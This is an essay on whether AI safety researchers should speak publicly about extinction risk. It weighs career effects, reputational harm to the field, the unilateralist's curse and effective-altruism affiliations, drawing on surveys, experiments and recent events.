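Some people may stay quiet because they think the law requires it. The relevant US law, the Hatch Act, limits the partisan activities of executive branch employees. The regulation that applies it, reproduced on FindLaw, lets an employee express opinions "privately and publicly on political subjects". According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Political Activities Quick Reference Chart*, even employees who are barred from making partisan campaign speeches or recruiting campaign workers may publicly state their personal opinions on issues and candidates.

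Federal employees asked the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, whether they could take sides over the war between Israel and Hamas. The office answered, in guidance carried by FEDweek, that such speech is political activity under the Act only if the speaker directs it at the success or failure of a political party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office. By that test, an official who says AI could cause human extinction is not engaging in political activity. She could, however, violate the Act by urging colleagues during working hours to vote for a candidate who had promised to prevent it.

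The UK's Civil Service Code is stricter in spirit. It requires officials to serve the government of the day impartially, keep the confidence of ministers, and behave so that a future government of another party could trust them equally. A serving official would find it hard to reconcile a public attack on the government's AI policy with the Code. But the Code governs people already in the civil service. It doesn't prohibit applicants from having published opinions, and it doesn't make the dangers of a technology a forbidden subject.

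A norm, more than a rule, discourages US congressional staff from speaking publicly. An aide speaks for the member she works for, so if she tells a reporter that governments should end the AI race, people will assume the member agrees. That is a good reason for her to leave interviews to the member, however respectable her opinion is, and it applies equally to other topics, such as farm subsidies. The norm doesn't cover what she said before she was hired, although a cautious office might ask whether an old statement could embarrass the member.

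AI companies have their own media policies. The formal rules for government jobs mostly apply after a person is hired, and they restrict partisanship and disloyalty far more than they restrict opinions about AI. Any penalty a government applicant faces for earlier statements comes from the discretion of whoever does the hiring.

### The Sagan effect

Academics who speak publicly may fear the "Sagan effect", the perception that visible, popular scientists are worse academics than those who stay out of public discussion. The National Academies' *The case for the science popularizer* (2024) quotes this definition from the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde. The effect is named after the astronomer Carl Sagan, a Cornell professor who wrote bestselling books and often appeared on television, which many of his colleagues disapproved of. Harvard refused him tenure in the 1960s, and the National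 Academy of Sciences later rejected his nomination for membership.

For Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* (October 2016), Martinez-Conde and two co-authors contacted 190 other well-known scientists who regularly spoke to the public and asked about their experiences. They got 81 responses. Many said public work had helped their careers, some described both good and bad effects, and a few reported mostly harm. One scientist, called Roger Smith in the article, became famous after a paper in *Science* and a popular TED talk. Grant reviewers then began complaining about his "overexposed" work, and his applications started to fail. He turned down a second TED talk and closed his laboratory to the press.

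The informal survey shows that retaliation happens, but it can't show how often. It probably missed the scientists who were hurt most, because it covered those who were still active and already successful with the public. Anyone who spoke out early in their career and had to leave research would not have been on the list. On the other hand, scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

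Some of the successful popularisers advised younger colleagues to wait. Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize and wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, warned that an assistant professor at a research university who writes books for a general audience will probably not get tenure. Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist, started writing for the public only after he had tenure and told others to do the same. People in AI safety heard similar advice, and here it comes from people who had judged candidates themselves.

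Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with much better data in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*. The CNRS, France's national research organisation, requires its scientists to report their public activities each year, including talks, school visits and newspaper interviews. Jensen and colleagues collected the reports of about 11,000 scientists for 2004 to 2006 and matched 3,659 of them to reliable publication records. They measured academic success mainly with the h-index, which is 20 for a scientist with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. They divided each scientist's h-index by the length of their career to compare people of different ages.

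Scientists who engaged with the public did slightly better than the rest. In the life sciences, their average yearly h-index was 0.81, against 0.75 for those who did no popularising. The gap was wider for prestigious activities such as dealing with the press (0.82 against 0.70), but there was no clear difference for open days. About 70% of researchers in Sagan's field, the study of the solar system and the universe, reported some public activity, among the highest shares of any field.

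The higher h-index of scientists who popularise their work contradicts the old insult that only failed scientists talk to the public, but it does not show that interviews make people better scientists. Jensen and colleagues think journalists tend to approach scientists who are already eminent, and that senior researchers have more reason and more freedom to speak for their institutions. After accounting for rank, Jensen's team found that the h-index no longer predicted who popularised.

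The promotion results matter more for the career argument. Over the three years, 586 of the scientists applied for promotion to a senior rank, and 179 succeeded. After adjusting for age, sex, field, citations and other outside work, those who popularised had about 1.5 times the odds of promotion of those who didn't. This result fell just short of conventional statistical significance and came mostly from the life sciences. For promotion to the next rank, 67 of 376 candidates succeeded. Those who popularised had slightly lower odds, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Jensen and colleagues conclude that public activity had almost no effect on careers in either direction.

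The French data are reassuring, but they don't refute Kahneman. CNRS researchers already have permanent jobs, so those in the sample risked a delayed promotion at worst, while Kahneman was talking about people who could lose their place in the profession. The activities were also less controversial. Explaining galaxies to a school class is unlikely to offend anyone on a promotion committee, whereas a machine learning researcher who says her field may kill everyone is criticising the work of the people who will judge her. If the Sagan effect is about jealousy or wasted time, AI safety researchers should suffer it about as much as astronomers do, but the French data have little bearing on whether colleagues punish criticism of the field.

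Academics may also confuse a lack of reward with a punishment. *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* describes interviews in which scientists complained that universities gave them little credit for public work, particularly in tenure decisions, and 19% called for more recognition of it. A researcher who spends a month giving interviews loses a month of research, but she can limit that loss by giving fewer, and it doesn't depend on what she says in them.

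### Getting hired by being known

Speaking out might help a person get an influential job. 80,000 Hours urges applicants to write online about AI policy, go to conferences and meet people in the field. It says that 20 or 30 informal chats over coffee are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington. It advises people who are hired to keep becoming more visible inside government by commenting on draft reports and earning a reputation as someone worth consulting.

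Published work lets employers check how good an applicant is. A hiring manager with 200 applications can't otherwise tell which of the clever graduates will do excellent work, and a bad hire is expensive. AI policy is also a young field, so few candidates have 20 years of experience, and officials may take a younger writer seriously if she knows the subject.

According to the donations essay, Dean Ball got his government job after writing prolifically about policy and building a large network through a conventional career at conservative and free-market institutions such as the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center. He had also more or less given up the chance of working for a Democratic administration. The author therefore disagrees with people in AI safety who sometimes cite him as proof that a good government job can come out of nowhere, which would be a reason to stay unobjectionable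 and wait for an offer. The author says nearly everyone they knew who got a good government post had first tried to establish themselves in policy circles, which takes about six months to a year.

If people get influential jobs because of what they have said publicly, an applicant who has stayed silent has avoided one reason for rejection but has also given employers less reason to hire her.

This evidence has the same weakness as the stories about donations, because we hear about the writers who were hired and not about those whose applications failed. It also doesn't show that employers welcome talk of extinction, since someone could become known for careful articles on chip exports without revealing what worries her most. The counter-case does show that saying less and being more employable are different goals that sometimes conflict. For someone who can write well about AI risk, the honest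 articles might even be the best ones in her portfolio.

### Permanent statements and reversible silence

The career argument for staying quiet is that it keeps options open. A quiet person can speak out later, but someone who has called for an end to the AI race can't take it back, since anyone can find the interview. This is partly true. According to the donations essay, making up for money given to the wrong political party is possible but hard. The donor would need a convincing explanation for the change of heart, no earlier switch of parties, and gifts to the new party about five times as large as those to the old one.

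But although a public statement stays on the record, its effect on a career depends on who reads it and when. Nobody can say what an administration will want ten years from now. The donations essay says it is unclear what even a President Vance would want after 2028. A student who deletes her opinions to suit one set of officials may find that their successors want people who were worried about AI early.

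A researcher who stays quiet also permanently loses some chances to inform people. If nobody tells a member of Congress about the danger while he is forming his view of AI, she can't go back and tell him then. She can still speak later, but her audience may have already made up its mind.

An influential job can also leave a student less free to speak than she was before. A professor with tenure can say what she likes because her job is very hard to take away, but a student who takes a job in a minister's office or on a congressional staff has to be discreet, and an awkward interview could end her career. Waiting for such a job makes sense if she wants to advise people privately once she has it, but much less sense if she plans to use it to warn the public.

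### Getting there in time

How long the wait is matters a great deal, and a simple model shows why. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Silence is the better choice when

Staying quiet to improve one's chance of getting an influential job makes sense if the expected benefit is greater than the value of speaking now. That benefit is the amount by which staying quiet raises the chance of getting the job, multiplied by the value of the job and by the chance that it will not come too late.

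Suppose a student has a 10% chance of reaching an influential post if she stays quiet and a 6% chance if she speaks out. If speaking now has a value of 1 and the post has a value of 100, the extra four percentage points from staying quiet are worth 4, provided she gets the post before the decisive choices are made. If that takes ten years, and there is a 5% risk each year that those choices are made, she has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of being in time. Silence is then worth about 2.4, so she should stay quiet. If the yearly risk is 20%, the chance falls to about 11% and silence is worth about 0.4, so she should speak out.

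| Years until the post | Value of silence at 5% yearly risk | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With a ten-year wait, speaking out becomes the better choice when the yearly risk exceeds about 13%. At 20%, silence would be worth it only if speaking out cut her chance of getting the post from 10% to below 1%. For someone who hopes to start next year, silence is better at every level of risk in the table. The argument for silence is therefore strongest for a person with an application under review and weakest for a first-year student, although newcomers have often been the ones told to stay quiet.

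The result is just as sensitive to the effect on hiring. The donations essay includes a guess that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes a civil service job about 20% harder to get. If that means one's chances fall by a fifth, and a public statement has the same effect, then the student's chance falls from 10% to 8%. Silence over ten years at the lower risk is then worth about 1.2, barely more than speaking. If her articles instead raise her chance to 12%, the left side of the formula becomes negative, and silence is never the better choice, however patient she is.

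The model leaves out a lot. It counts speaking as a single act worth 1, but a person who stays quiet for ten years gives up ten years of speaking. If each of those years were worth 0.25, they would add up to 2.5, slightly more than silence is worth at the lower risk. The model also includes every other consequence of speech, such as any harm to the field, in the value of speaking now, which could make that value negative. Finally, it treats "too late" as a single moment, whereas 80,000 Hours describes policy as a series of windows that open and close. Someone who misses one may catch another, so her yearly risk should be lower than if there were only one decision to influence.

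The donations essay suggests that in an emergency, or if the government took over the AI companies, officials might have to hire many experts quickly and would probably overlook things that would normally disqualify them. Its example is the Manhattan Project, which employed Robert Oppenheimer despite his known ties to the Communist Party. If so, past public statements would do the least damage when the jobs mattered most. This is one wartime example, and the government later revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, but it suggests that the gap between 10% and 6% may not hold in a crisis.

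The essay also proposes a sensible way to divide the burden. Its author expects that only one to five people from the field will need to take very senior government roles, and that most technical researchers will never have good reason to work in government. The author still asks a wider group to be cautious about donations. People who are seriously considering a policy career and would work for a Republican administration should generally give nothing to politicians, and neither should college students who are unsure what they want to do. Anyone who would be exceptionally good in a Republican administration should avoid giving to Democrats, even if she has other plans. The author would like most other technical people to donate. The same reasoning applied to speech would give undecided students and likely officials a reason to be careful in public, but would give much less reason to an established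 researcher who plans to stay in her laboratory and has no unusual gift for government.

### Whether she will ever speak

*The career and the community* favours building career capital first, but concedes that many people build it and never use it for what they originally wanted. It also takes seriously the worry that people's values drift when they spend years among colleagues who don't share them.

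People who keep quiet to get an influential job may keep putting off speaking out, because each job also helps them get the next one. A student keeps quiet to become a staffer, then to join a committee's staff, and then because she might be appointed to an agency after the election. At every stage she can decide to wait again, because there is always a more influential post ahead and she now has more to lose. Kahneman's advice partly reflects this pattern, since he thought academics should stick to research until they got tenure "and quite a bit later".

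People also adapt to what their surroundings reward. The roboticist Dennis Hong told Scientific American that he is a celebrity in South Korea, where he grew up, but does no public work in the United States because academics there would doubt that he was a real researcher. Hong has managed to behave differently for each audience, but someone who only ever stays quiet might find it hard to start speaking out after ten years, and by then her friends and colleagues will be people who have never heard her say what she thinks.

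Someone in an influential job can act on her concerns about AI without speaking publicly. An aide who privately persuades a legislator to add a reporting requirement to a bill has used her post, even if the public never hears of it. But speaking frankly in private also takes practice, and a person who has avoided the subject everywhere for fear of looking odd may keep avoiding it in the legislator's office.

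No study appears to have followed people who planned to stay quiet and speak later, so it is unknown how many eventually spoke. In the model, with a ten-year wait and the lower yearly risk, silence was worth about 2.4 times as much to the student as speaking now, assuming she would certainly use the post. If the chance that she uses it is below about 42%, she would do better to speak now.

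## Whether speaking out can damage the field

A researcher who can do without a government job may still hesitate to tell a reporter that the AI race could kill everyone, because saying so might hurt other researchers. If she comes across as a crank, the next researcher who asks an official for a meeting may not get one. On this view, a low profile protects the whole field, and someone who speaks freely risks other researchers' reputations as well as her own.

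A safety researcher who speaks out could damage the field in four ways. She could give outsiders a bad first impression of a small field, or raise the alarm so early that people have stopped listening by the time the danger arrives. She could also add to polarisation, in which a position on an issue comes to mark membership of a political side, or make AI sound so powerful that somebody hurries to build it first. These risks call for different precautions. If she adds that nobody knows when the danger will come, she is less likely to look foolish in five years, but an ambitious investor may be just as eager to fund powerful AI.

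### First impressions

Wiblin and Lempel's 2018 warning about fragile fields was largely about first impressions. 80,000 Hours now lists several signs that a field is fragile, and two of them fit AI safety well. The first is that experts disagree and the problem is hard to measure, so outsiders judge the problem by the people who work on it. The second is conflict with another group, which can use one person's mistake to make everyone in the field look bad.

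The organisation uses the story of Ignaz Semmelweis to illustrate why good communication matters. Semmelweis was a doctor who realised in 1847 that handwashing could save patients' lives. His colleagues went along with him at first, and infections on his unit fell sharply. After several misunderstandings and quarrels, they came to regard him as a crank and demoted him. The hospital gave up handwashing, and thousands of patients died over the following decades before researchers proved him right. He might have saved many of them by being more tactful, but not by keeping his discovery to himself.

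80,000 Hours thinks reputational risk is much less of a concern in a large, established field. In 2015, an interview about AI risk could easily be the first thing a reader had heard on the subject. The public now hears about it from more sources, so the risk that a clumsy interview will damage the field is a much weaker reason to stay silent. That risk still matters with particular listeners, such as a legislator who has never met anyone from the field.

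### An alarm that comes too early

In 2023 many prominent AI scientists and company heads endorsed warnings about extinction, and political leaders promised to look into them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that these efforts might have been "too successful too soon". He thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but the public was hearing that it was close.

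If he was right about the timing, people would spend the next few years enjoying the benefits of AI and complaining about its ordinary harms, and nothing close to extinction would happen. By 2028 the outcry of 2023 would look silly. He compared that outcry to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that many people remember as a false prophecy of collapse. Politicians who had embarrassed themselves once would then be harder to persuade, just as the real danger approached.

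Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the push for public awareness might well prove necessary, even if the danger was decades away, and he did not ask anyone to be quiet. He wanted people to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and to explain why it still needed attention now. He also advised them to work with researchers who study AI's present harms, partly because those researchers were likely to look right in five years. The two groups already agreed on some proposals, such as external evaluation of AI systems and rules on liability.

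Readers disagreed about whether the public would feel deceived. One thought that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033, so nobody would accuse those who had warned about it of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that this was a strong counter-argument and plausible, or even likely. Another reader thought impressive products would make matters worse, because people who benefited from AI and never saw the predicted disasters would conclude that the "doomers" had delayed something wonderful.

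Three years later, the public is still wary of AI. In spring 2026, Transformer cited an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But it also cited a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. So far, Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics have been right that concern about AI would last, and he has been right that people would care more about its present harms. He also expected a backlash, mainly from sceptical AI researchers. Part of the backlash has come from Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, which has reported raising more than $75 million.

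It isn't 2028 yet, and he was describing a world in which dangerous AI takes more than a decade to arrive, so events can't have refuted him. His advice is easy to follow in any case. A researcher who tells a reporter that AI will kill everyone by 2028 risks the field's credibility if the year passes without disaster. She can avoid that risk by saying that AI could kill everyone and that she doesn't know when.

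### A prize worth racing for

According to Transformer, some people in the field kept quiet because they feared that public or political attention might set off a race towards superintelligence, and they thought they should work on preventing disaster as discreetly as possible. Transformer argues that this fear wasn't paranoid, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

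A warning about AI contains two claims, that AI could become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity and that nobody knows how to control it. A listener who believes the first claim but thinks he could control such an AI has a reason to build it. Fear of a rival has a similar effect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

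OpenAI's origins are a poor argument for keeping a low public profile, though. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had spoken at the closed meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and OpenAI launched that December. The executives, investors and officials who can start a race are the same people researchers were talking to in private, so hiding their fears from the public does little to prevent one.

The fear of starting an AI race also made more sense before the race began. Investors and governments have known for years that AI might become extremely powerful, and they won't learn anything new from one more interview about extinction. A researcher might still do harm by revealing a specific technique or weakness. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers often can't tell which information is sensitive, and that publicising a threat can alert people who want to use it. But a researcher can withhold such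 details and still speak publicly.

### Candidates, policies and protests

Researchers have tested whether scientists lose the public's trust by taking sides. Their experiments concern climate change and COVID-19, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they show that the effect on trust depends greatly on what a scientist takes sides on.

Endorsing a candidate did the most damage in these experiments. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The following summer, Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), showing half of them a summary of the endorsement and the other half a message about *Nature*'s new visual design. Among Trump supporters, seeing the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a large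 effect, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63.

During a surge of infections, Zhang also offered the participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article 37% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had. The endorsement made Biden supporters trust *Nature* only slightly more, and Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

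Advocating a policy seems to be much safer. John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,235 Americans read about a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then saw one of six Facebook posts by him. Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes the posts as ranging from a plain report of carbon dioxide levels to calls for action and endorsements of particular policies. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

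Kotcher's team suggested that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. In AI safety, critics could likewise suspect an ulterior motive behind a policy that happened to favour one company. The scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but cautioned, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

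Protest does more damage, at least when it is disruptive. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which Americans compared activist scientists with non-activist ones. In the first experiment, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave interviews and public lectures. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

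The second experiment, with 636 participants, compared an activist scientist who had recently been arrested at a railway blockade with a scientist who only taught and did research. Participants rated the activist's expertise at 5.42, compared with 6.24 for the other scientist. They also said they were less likely to act on the problem the activist studied. These losses were greater among people with little trust in science, the people a campaign most needs to win over.

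Another experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that scientists' participation in climate protests had no effect on any outcome. It may not have been an adequate test, since only 29% of the participants who read about a scientist's involvement mentioned it when describing the article. Kotcher's experiment could also have missed a small effect, because only about 200 people read each of his posts, too few to detect a loss as small as the one Thürmer and colleagues found for ordinary activism.

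The argument for collective silence depends on how far distrust of a researcher who speaks out spreads to the rest of the field. Thürmer's team and Zhang both measured this. The table shows the losses of trust in standard deviations.

| What people read about | Loss of trust in whoever acted | Loss of trust in the wider field |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* endorses Biden, as seen by Trump supporters (Zhang) | 0.85 (informed), 0.63 (unbiased) | 0.13 (informed), 0.16 (unbiased) |
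| A scientist's arrest at a blockade (Thürmer and colleagues) | 0.63 (expertise) | 0.25 |

Other scientists lost some trust, but much less than *Nature* or the arrested activist did. Even these smaller losses may be overestimated. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) confirmed that *Nature* lost a great deal of trust, but its additional tests gave weaker evidence that scientists in general lost trust. In Kotcher's experiment, most of the posts had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists as a group.

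If these results carry over to AI, a researcher who tells a reporter that the AI race is dangerous puts the field at little risk, and one who endorses a candidate puts it at somewhat more. But climate science was an old and well-known discipline by 2017, and a newer field might suffer more from one person's mistake. The experiments also didn't test the claim that everyone might die. The participants were members of the public who read a few paragraphs, and officials or colleagues might react differently. *Advocacy*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, likewise says that a scientist who campaigns might lose credibility with her peers even if the public doesn't mind.

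### Speaking only about AI

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, advises people who warn about AI in public to speak plainly about the risk, offer solutions, and keep the rest of their politics for friends and family. One of its staff, a former physicist, tells them that they are experts, who have earned attention on one subject, and not influencers, whose followers want their opinions on everything.

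His reasoning is mostly about polarisation. People across the political spectrum worry about AI, so an expert who attacks one side loses some of her audience. The AI industry can also quote the attack against her when she next tries to persuade politicians from that side, and against her colleagues too. She gains very little, since hardly anyone will change their mind about, say, immigration because an AI researcher posted about it.

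The ControlAI writer cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, talked with Senator Bernie Sanders. Hinton kept making political remarks that Sanders probably agreed with, but Sanders kept steering him back to AI, apparently because Hinton was more useful to him as a scientist than as another critic of the other party.

Some readers thought this advice was out of date. One said that experts who claim to be neutral, but whose politics everyone can guess, are unpopular at the moment. This reader thought that audiences are very good at working out what even a careful speaker leaves unsaid, and that experts have quickly lost credibility by trying to hide their opinions. The reader thought it better to state an unpopular opinion openly and separate it from the evidence. Another reader said that the public now distrusts professionals more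 than ever, while influencers shape elections and policy, and that communicators had tried sounding professional about climate change and vaccines and failed.

A reader who defended the advice answered that more than 100 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk, which would have seemed impossible two years earlier. The reader thought experts get ignored because they sound passive, and that a researcher can speak with conviction about AI without joining a political side.

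Zhang's experiment partly supports the claim that audiences guess a speaker's politics anyway. Before showing participants the message, he asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it wasn't likely at all lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had. Stating a political view is therefore less risky for someone whose politics are already obvious, and most risky for a researcher nobody has heard of. But even the people who fully expected the endorsement trusted *Nature* less after reading about it.

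Another suggestion was that safety researchers should join both political sides, so that every voter hears about the danger from someone they trust. This might work for a field with hundreds of famous spokespeople. In the ControlAI discussion, someone replied that most researchers aren't famous, and that each may be the first informed person a listener hears on the subject. If the listener dislikes that researcher's politics, he won't look for another researcher who shares his views.

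ControlAI's advice is hard to follow when AI itself becomes a party issue. A participant in the discussion suggested that an expert asked such a question should summarise the different positions fairly, then explain how the risk from AI bears on them. That is good advice for a question about whether a ban on superintelligence would hurt the economy, but it helps less when a reporter asks whether the president's AI policy is reckless and the expert thinks it is.

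### Other people's conduct

Even a careful researcher can't control what other people do in the name of AI safety. In March 2026, campaigners gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a protest called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The speakers included Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI. The protest was peaceful, and its demands were fairly hedged. Organisers wanted company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too.

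In the early hours of 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection to the man arrested earlier.

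An opponent of AI safety could use the attack to portray everyone who talks about extinction as dangerous. A researcher might also worry that her own warnings could push an unstable listener towards violence. Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a movement that could turn people's anger into political action. It also pointed out that climate campaigners have spent decades telling the public that the stakes are existential, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The case of one alleged attacker is not enough evidence to show which argument is stronger.

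The risk to the field depends more on a researcher's choice of words than on whether she speaks publicly. She can call for governments to stop the AI race without advocating arson. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the companies' laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

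The policy commentator Anton Leicht is wary of a mass movement. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that badly run popular campaigning could ruin both. He also expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints about AI to eventually drop the issue of human extinction. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answered that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the people who take part will shape the law.

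The danger of guilt by association is a better argument for speaking carefully than for saying nothing. If 80,000 Hours is right that people judge a group by what they take to be a typical member, the field benefits when measured people are easy to find. A cautious researcher who stays out of the newspapers doesn't prevent protests, podcasts or attacks, and she leaves the public with one fewer measured person to judge the field by.

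### Who should decide

Some statements could harm the field, and well-meaning people will disagree about which ones. The unilateralist's curse is an argument against letting each of them decide alone. It applies when any one of many people can bring about a result for everyone by acting alone. The most optimistic person then decides for the group, so harmful acts happen too often. This can happen even if no one is selfish and people aren't too optimistic on average.

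Bostrom and colleagues give a simple model of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a public statement would do harm, with a true value of −1, but nobody knows this. Each person independently estimates the value and speaks if their estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average but have a standard error of 1, so one person will speak wrongly 16% of the time. If N people could each make the statement and each has a probability p of speaking wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten people, that chance is 82%.

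The same arithmetic leads to too much silence if each person has a veto. Suppose the statement would do good, with a true value of +1, but it goes out only if nobody objects. Each of the ten people will wrongly object 16% of the time, so the group will block the statement 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as part of the same curse, and their examples include the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The table applies their model to ten people under four rules.

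| Rule | A harmful statement (−1) goes out | A useful statement (+1) goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may speak | 82% | almost always |
| Anyone may veto | almost never | 18% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least six must agree | 0.2% | 99% |

A vote does far better than letting each researcher decide alone or giving everyone a veto. A researcher who asks ten colleagues about an article and drops it because one of them is worried has given each of them a veto, though she may think she is avoiding the unilateralist's curse. She should ask how many of them favor publishing. Joint letters also give everyone a veto if any signatory can strike out a sentence.

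When people can't consult each other, Bostrom and colleagues say each should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above some threshold greater than zero. In a version of their model where harmful and useful initiatives are equally likely, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Each person could also imagine how everyone able to act would vote, and follow the result. These methods work less well when people misjudge what their colleagues think, which is likely in a field where many have kept their opinions to themselves.

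Consultation also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If all ten people overestimate the value of the harmful statement by 1 because they have read the same mistaken article, each has a 50% chance of favouring it, and there is a 38% chance that at least six will. They could also share an exaggerated fear of publicity, so friends in the same small field who learned the same advice from each other are a poor check on that advice.

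Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone an initiative would affect. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those papers presumably opposed the leak, but many outsiders might have voted for it. AI risk affects everyone, and the public might well want to hear what researchers believe even if most researchers would rather not tell them.

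The model fits some statements about AI much better than others. It fits the disclosure of a secret, because one person can reveal it and nobody can take it back. A researcher who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating what Bostrom told a large audience in 2014. Her interview may do a little good or a little harm, but she isn't deciding for the whole field whether the public hears the idea. She has much more reason to consult colleagues before she publishes a dangerous discovery, speaks in the name of an organisation, or plans a blockade.

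Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their case for conformity, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. They accept that their principle would make things worse in a group that already leans too far against acting alone. AI safety researchers may be such a group when deciding whether to speak publicly, because the field spent years telling newcomers to be careful, and Wiblin and Lempel expected the most cautious people to take that advice most seriously.

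## Whether to hide ties to effective altruism

A researcher who is blunt about AI risk may still hide who pays her salary. Hiding affiliations has to be justified separately from staying quiet about AI risk, because naming a funder can't start an AI race or raise a false alarm. Listeners care about her affiliations because they use them to guess what else she believes and whose interests she might be serving.

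### Why people in policy kept quiet

One policy worker has described online how they hid their ties to effective altruism (EA). They started as a civil servant when EA had a mixed reputation in government, and they mentioned their involvement only to people they trusted. They avoided leaving any permanent record of it and sometimes deliberately distanced themselves from the movement. They liked the flexibility this gave them, since a known tie might count against them if they ever ran for office.

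Later they wondered whether this caution had limited their impact and the spread of ideas they cared about. They wanted giving to effective charities to become normal, and people couldn't copy their example without seeing it, so they decided to be more open. By then openness had fairly few downsides, because they worked for an organisation that people already linked to the movement, and most people they met either hadn't heard of effective altruism or thought well enough of it once it was explained. We can't tell from their account whether they would have had the same career if they had been open from the start.

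*On owning our EA affiliation* (Pham, 2024) gives examples of problems the EA label can cause. Pham organised events for EA Switzerland, and people sometimes refused to speak at them or even share them, for public relations reasons. This seemed especially common in policy. One person would have been happy to take part if the event had used a different name. An employer also once turned Pham down partly because of the affiliation.

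Other people avoid the label because it would mislead. A development economist replied to Pham that her colleagues understand "EA" to mean someone who cares about cost-effectiveness, which is true of her. Strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area would take it to mean that she worries about AI risk, which she doesn't. She doesn't hide the connection, but she rarely mentions it there.

Before FTX collapsed, ties to effective altruism seem to have done most people little harm. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, cited in the same discussion, the most common answer was that involvement had not affected their reputation, and substantially more people reported mostly good effects than mostly bad ones. One reader objected that people can't count the opportunities they lost to prejudice. The person who cited the survey also warned that results might be worse in some areas of policy.

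### What FTX and politics did to the label

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's main funders and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune to give away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

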